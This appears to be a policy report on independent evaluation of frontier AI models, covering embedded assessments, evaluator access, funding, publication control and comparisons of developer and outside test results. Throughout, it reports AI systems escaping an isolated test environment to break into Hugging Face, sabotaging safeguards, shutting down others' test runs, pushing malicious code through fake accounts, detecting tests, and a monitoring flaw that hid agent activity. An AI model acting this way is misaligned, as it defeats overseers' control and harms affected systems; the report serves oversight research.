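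METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Among other weaknesses, METR found that a small configuration change could mislabel an agent's activity and make monitoring much less likely. METR said this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another fault had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of METR finding it.

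In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to extra visits when early drafts of their report raised further questions. They could ask staff how the data had been put together and request more complete records.

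Even though the evaluators worked on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Their small team also had far too much material to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A company might consider a visitor safer than a remote tester because remote access often means sending login details over the internet, where someone could steal them. On site, the company can supply the laptop, record what the visitor does and stop files from leaving. It has less control over what the visitor overhears. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before taking a job with a competitor.

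The Frontier Model Forum would give evaluators the minimum access they need, while Charnock and colleagues would give them whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. The second rule seems better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator can't always justify a request before knowing what is there.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk team. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support.

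A permanent presence would let evaluators notice when a company changes its systems and check whether it has fixed a fault. The United States already stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. Rotating the evaluators would help, but their knowledge of the company's systems would leave with them, so Charnock et al. also suggest having the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

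### Who chooses and who pays

When testing requires special access, the developer usually decides whom to invite. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline the offer. Payment never depends on the results.

That rule removes the most direct incentive, but an evaluator may still worry that the developer won't invite them back after a harsh report. Refusing payment doesn't solve this, since the evaluator still needs access to the model. Government institutes have their own funding, but they face a milder version of the same problem because they also depend on developers for early access to closed models.

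Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Banning evaluators who have any past connection to a developer would probably go too far in AI, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked with one.

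Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first members. This could make evaluators less financially dependent on the company whose model they assess. The industry would still be paying, so the fund would be more convincing if someone outside the industry chose the evaluators.

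Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded assessments, evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the company they assess, and keep full editorial control. They should also refuse any payment or other reward that depends on the result.

### Who may publish

OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside reports to protect confidential information and check facts. Published extracts from its contracts give it broader control than this. One requires an evaluator's publications to be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing" and does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

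The same extract treats the output of any unreleased model, version or snapshot as confidential. A helpful-only model normally stays unreleased after the public version comes out, so an evaluator's best evidence about what the model can do may remain confidential. Another extract is more permissive. It allows non-commercial researchers to publish results from the public version without approval, and it lifts confidentiality from most other information after two years.

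Evaluators such as SecureBio have published critical findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where the evidence is incomplete.

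OpenAI had more control over the Hugging Face investigation. It could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators explained how much the removals mattered, which is a useful safeguard for readers.

Amodei has proposed letting developers remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to somebody else, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. An unfavourable finding can also be commercially sensitive, however. News that a company's monitoring has failed could drive away customers, so the company could call it commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would state whether any removal affects the conclusions. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with a public response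 from the developer.

Evaluators withhold hazardous details too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that they should otherwise publish enough for readers to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. In its May guide, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing, which model version and safeguards they used, how much computing they allowed, and how they checked for refusals, cheating and faulty tasks. If the model was still improving when the allowed computing ran out, the report should call the score a lower limit. Evaluators can publish most of this without revealing any test questions.

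### What is voluntary and what the rules require

Developers' safety policies give them wide discretion over when to use outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to do so "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Government testing can also depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with CAISI and AISI and credits them with improvements to OpenAI's systems.

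The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It calls on the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, and says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Evaluators must also have "appropriate" access, which can mean access that follows best practice, matches the state of the art, or is more innovative.

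Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that this is their own reading and that others may disagree. The code defines best practice by what developers generally accept, so the standard could be low if most of them offer little access, though it would be harder for them to argue for fewer days.

Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the relevant section of the law. Neither requirement obliges a company to let outsiders design tests of its model. An auditor could find that a company had complied without learning whether its biology tests were any good.

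Embedded assessments remain voluntary. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix the faults. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They expect the last step to be hard to establish, because a company that dislikes it can decline to host the evaluators.

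## What outside tests found that developers' tests did not

Developers publish many of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The cards often summarise outside tests too, so readers can sometimes compare the developer's results with outside results for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in biology and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, both from April 2026, allow a fairly close comparison.

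### GPT-5.5 in biology

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports seven biology tests that it ran itself. One used 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and GPT-5.5 beat the expert baseline of 22.1%. SecureBio ran its own set of 322 questions and found that the model outscored every expert. The results agree, which is good evidence that both organisations ran the test properly. But the agreement shows very little about whether they asked the right questions, because many of the questions are probably the same.

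| | OpenAI's own tests | SecureBio's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above the expert baseline | Above every expert |
| Finding errors in published laboratory instructions | Below a consensus of experts (54%) | – |
| Tacit knowledge about each stage of a biological threat | Below a consensus of experts (80%) | – |
| Picking out the one protein that works | 0.4% | – |
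| Designing proteins with AI tools | – | Too many refusals to judge |
| Open conversations with biologists | – | Strong reasoning, little practical detail on risky topics |
| Comparison with other companies' models | – | Highest virology score at the time |

GPT-5.5 beat every expert in SecureBio's virology test but fell short of the experts in two of OpenAI's. These results are compatible because the tests used different questions and different standards. SecureBio compared the model with individual experts, while OpenAI compared it with an expert consensus, which is usually harder to beat. If five people each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time.

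OpenAI had also tested practical knowledge with TroubleshootingBench. The company asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, then invent three realistic mistakes for each. The procedures weren't available online, so a model couldn't have memorised them. This is similar to SecureBio's approach, and it is evidence that developers don't only ask textbook questions.

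Some of OpenAI's other tests are less convincing. The company decided in advance to investigate further if scores on a test of biochemistry knowledge rose by 30 percentage points from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, compared with 31.0% for GPT-5.4. Under that threshold, two successive models could each gain 25 points, taking the score from 31% to 81%, without triggering an investigation.

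In OpenAI's protein test, GPT-5.5 saw five similar candidates, only one of which worked. Given four tries, it succeeded 0.4% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that it had minimal ability. But if success required labelling all five correctly, tossing a coin for each candidate would succeed at least once in four tries about 12% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic mistake. For example, the model may have accepted too many candidates because OpenAI hadn't told it that only one worked. Refusals interfered with SecureBio's protein-design test, so neither organization got a clear measure of this ability.

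OpenAI and SecureBio describe GPT-5.5's caution differently. In its summary of SecureBio's work, OpenAI wrote that the model had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. SecureBio, in its own report, described the model's behaviour as "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4. SecureBio's refusal scores don't show which description is right, because it tested the two models with different filters. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft, but an outside tester's own report, if there is one, is a better source for its findings than the developer's summary.

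OpenAI's summary is the only source for CAISI's biology tests. Unlike SecureBio, CAISI had a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. It tested how much this version might help experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This is reassuring, but hard to weigh without knowing what the scenarios were.

### Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity

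Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large advance in hacking. The model succeeded on every attempt at the 35 public Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also wrote working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser's code far more reliably than earlier models.

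Nearly all the successful attempts in the Firefox test depended on the same two flaws, so the score could have reflected luck with those flaws more than general skill. Anthropic checked this itself by removing both flaws and running the test again, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

AISI also found a large advance, but it tested whether Mythos Preview could get through a whole simulated company network, while Anthropic concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws in individual programs. AISI compared the model with OpenAI's models on the same tasks. Its private puzzles also left more room to measure further improvement, since Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level.

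Anthropic's and AISI's accounts of the network attack agree closely, but they aren't independent. Anthropic's card includes results from outside partners, and although that section doesn't name them, the description matches AISI's range. Both organisations conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and warn that the range had no active defences. Anthropic estimates that the work would take an expert over 10 hours and AISI estimates 20, so the figures differ mainly in precision.

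More importantly, the outside results in Anthropic's card came from an early snapshot of the model, which failed to complete a second range simulating an industrial control system. Anthropic treated that failure as a limit on how much the model had improved. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April was much stronger and later completed the industrial range. The outside result in the card, though accurate for the snapshot, therefore understated the capabilities of the model that people were using.

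The two versions of Mythos Preview also confused the public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this was true of the early version, but that several of the tests people had compared them on were too close to saturated to show the later version's lead. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks, the later version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

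This index is only partly independent, because it includes results that Anthropic and OpenAI produced themselves. But it covers more than either Anthropic or AISI could alone, and it separates exploiting known flaws from finding new ones, two skills that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at the first, but was less sure about the second.

The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may be better at finding flaws than older models, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. To measure the improvement, somebody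 would have to give an older model the same code and budget. Neither Anthropic's card nor AISI's report includes that comparison.

### Six reasons for different results

Similar differences appear throughout the published evaluations.

| Cause | Case | Difference in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | The model looked about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two on DeepSeek's chosen tests |
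| Other users | The Oxford study of medical advice | People using chatbots named a relevant illness much less often than the chatbots did alone |
| More computing effort | Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's company network | The average rose from 9.8 steps to 16 |
| A physical setting | Active Site's laboratory trial | Models that beat virologists in writing gave novices no clear help in finishing the work |
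| A different version | SecureBio's test of a helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol | The variant set a record on a task that the launch version refused |
| Comparison across companies | SecureBio's test of refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90% |

Most of these six cases show that changing the test method can greatly change the result, whoever does the testing. The Oxford researchers tested the models alone and with people, and AISI ran both the small and the large token budgets. Active Site's result contrasts with written tests, including those from SecureBio, another outsider. Most of the cases do not involve an outsider correcting a developer, though the dispute over DeepSeek V4 comes closest to directly contradicting a developer's published claim.

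Outside tests do not always make a model look more dangerous. Using more computation and versions that did not refuse requests tended to raise estimates of what models could do, while tests with real users and in a real laboratory lowered them. An evaluator who used only the methods that raise estimates would be more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

Scoring rules can affect results as much as the choice of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 simulated networks in OpenAI's own tests, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A model that succeeded on only 10% of attempts would pass such a network about 81% of the time. On another set of 11 long hacking tasks, the outside firm Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once, but that its average success rate was 26%. The number of tasks solved at least once is more relevant to the threat from a patient attacker,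 but estimating the cost of an attack requires the average success rate.

These causes often occur together. The Mount Sinai triage study and OpenAI's HealthBench used different conversations and different marking schemes, and nobody can say how much each difference affects the results. Even one evaluator's result may vary between publications. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company network in one of ten attempts, while later accounts give two and three. Without the version, token budget and date of each run, readers cannot tell whether the model, the test or the sample of attempts changed.

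Outside testers have also found weaknesses in the safeguards of several frontier models.

### Where developers have the advantage

Developers can test a model while training it and compare dozens of versions. They also have tasks that outsiders would struggle to get. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, and on 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. It also let the model search for flaws in widely used software for days at a time, using a system that could follow many lines of investigation at once. An outsider with a week of access could hardly have built and run all these tests.

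Access to a model's internal calculations also helps evaluators. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering, without writing it down, whether it was being tested. An evaluator who could read only the model's answers and written reasoning would have missed these signs, which matter for interpreting all the other behavioural results.

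Outside testers may run out of time. One group gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas. The testers had time for few of the long experiments the work needed, so they couldn't tell whether it would have found the fifth. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR judged the results consistent with the existing trend, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

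Outside tests can also be faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four break-ins by the company's models to misconfigured tests built by the same evaluation partner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for similar cases, which no outsider could have done, and found no others as serious.

But more time and access don't guarantee that a developer will notice a problem. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions inside the company, such as shutting down other people's test runs. Anthropic admits it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first began using them. Its automated tests couldn't imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the problem occurred. Anthropic discovered it by using the model, an advantage outsiders lack, but by then the model was already acting on real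 systems.

Outside tests also found that when the record of a task showed Mythos Preview already sabotaging its safeguards, the model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging them. This was an exception to Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, meaning the least inclined to act against the company's intentions.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

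Outsiders can agree with a developer's conclusion but reject much of its reasoning. Anthropic regularly reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 edition, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue aims nobody gave them, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several separate claims. Its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed. The bad behaviour Anthropic knows about is unlikely to be very harmful, and severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If a model tried to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

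In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

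The reason for a low risk rating affects what to expect from the next model, so two people who agree on today's rating can disagree about whether it will hold in a year. If good training and monitoring keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve. But if the risk is low because models can't yet do much damage, it could rise with the next big gain in ability, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse.

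Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, without testing any models, and they describe the result as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. Examples in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

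METR has had similar doubts about Anthropic's claims on automated research, where AI could speed up progress too much for people to manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

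Outside testers and developers can also agree on the evidence but disagree about the explanation. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests after it attacked a real software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed on whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests.

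### Whether the developer really missed it

When an outsider publishes something a developer hasn't, people outside the company often can't tell whether the developer already knew it. The developer may have found the same thing and kept it private, or known about it and thought it unimportant. It may also never have looked, because answering the question wasn't its job. OpenAI, for example, has less reason than SecureBio to publish a ranking that includes its competitors' models.

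Anthropic's models began to improve faster around the time of Mythos Preview, and one possible explanation was that AI was speeding up the company's research. After interviewing the researchers involved, Anthropic concluded that people were responsible for the gains it could identify. It called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details would reveal its methods. It gave outside reviewers more information. Someone who read only the system card might have thought that Anthropic had hardly investigated the question.

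Outside reviewers may then face the same restriction on what they can publish. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR or Anthropic may therefore have had evidence that the report doesn't include.

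The monitoring examples show that private evidence doesn't always favour the developer. So it would be wrong to assume either that a developer has a good answer in its files or that it has something to hide.

Some misses are certain because the company has admitted them. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Its first search for break-ins during cyber tests covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which a model had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in that set. METR hadn't found the incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either without having to prepare material for METR. A count of outsiders' discoveries would leave out this benefit.

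A developer's reaction to an outside test can also hint at whether its own tests missed a problem. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra soon after SecureBio reported weak refusals in an early variant. Either OpenAI hadn't known about them, or it had known and acted only after SecureBio raised the matter. The outside test made a difference in both cases, but only the first would mean that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. By contrast, OpenAI's own benchmark, HealthBench, had shown that models were unreliable in emergencies before the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health.

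In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies should publish more of their evidence, because the science of measuring loss of control is too young for anyone to rely on private judgement. Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If companies published more, it would be easier to tell whether a developer's tests missed a problem or found it but the result wasn't published, although some details would help attackers or competitors.

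A developer could answer the question for a particular test without publishing those details. Before giving an evaluator access, it could give an independent party its own test results and a forecast of what the evaluator would find. After the evaluation, the independent party could report which of the evaluator's findings the developer had already made, which it had only forecast, and which it had neither made nor forecast. The forecasts would have to be specific, since a developer that predicted "some weaknesses in biology" could claim to have expected almost any finding in that field.
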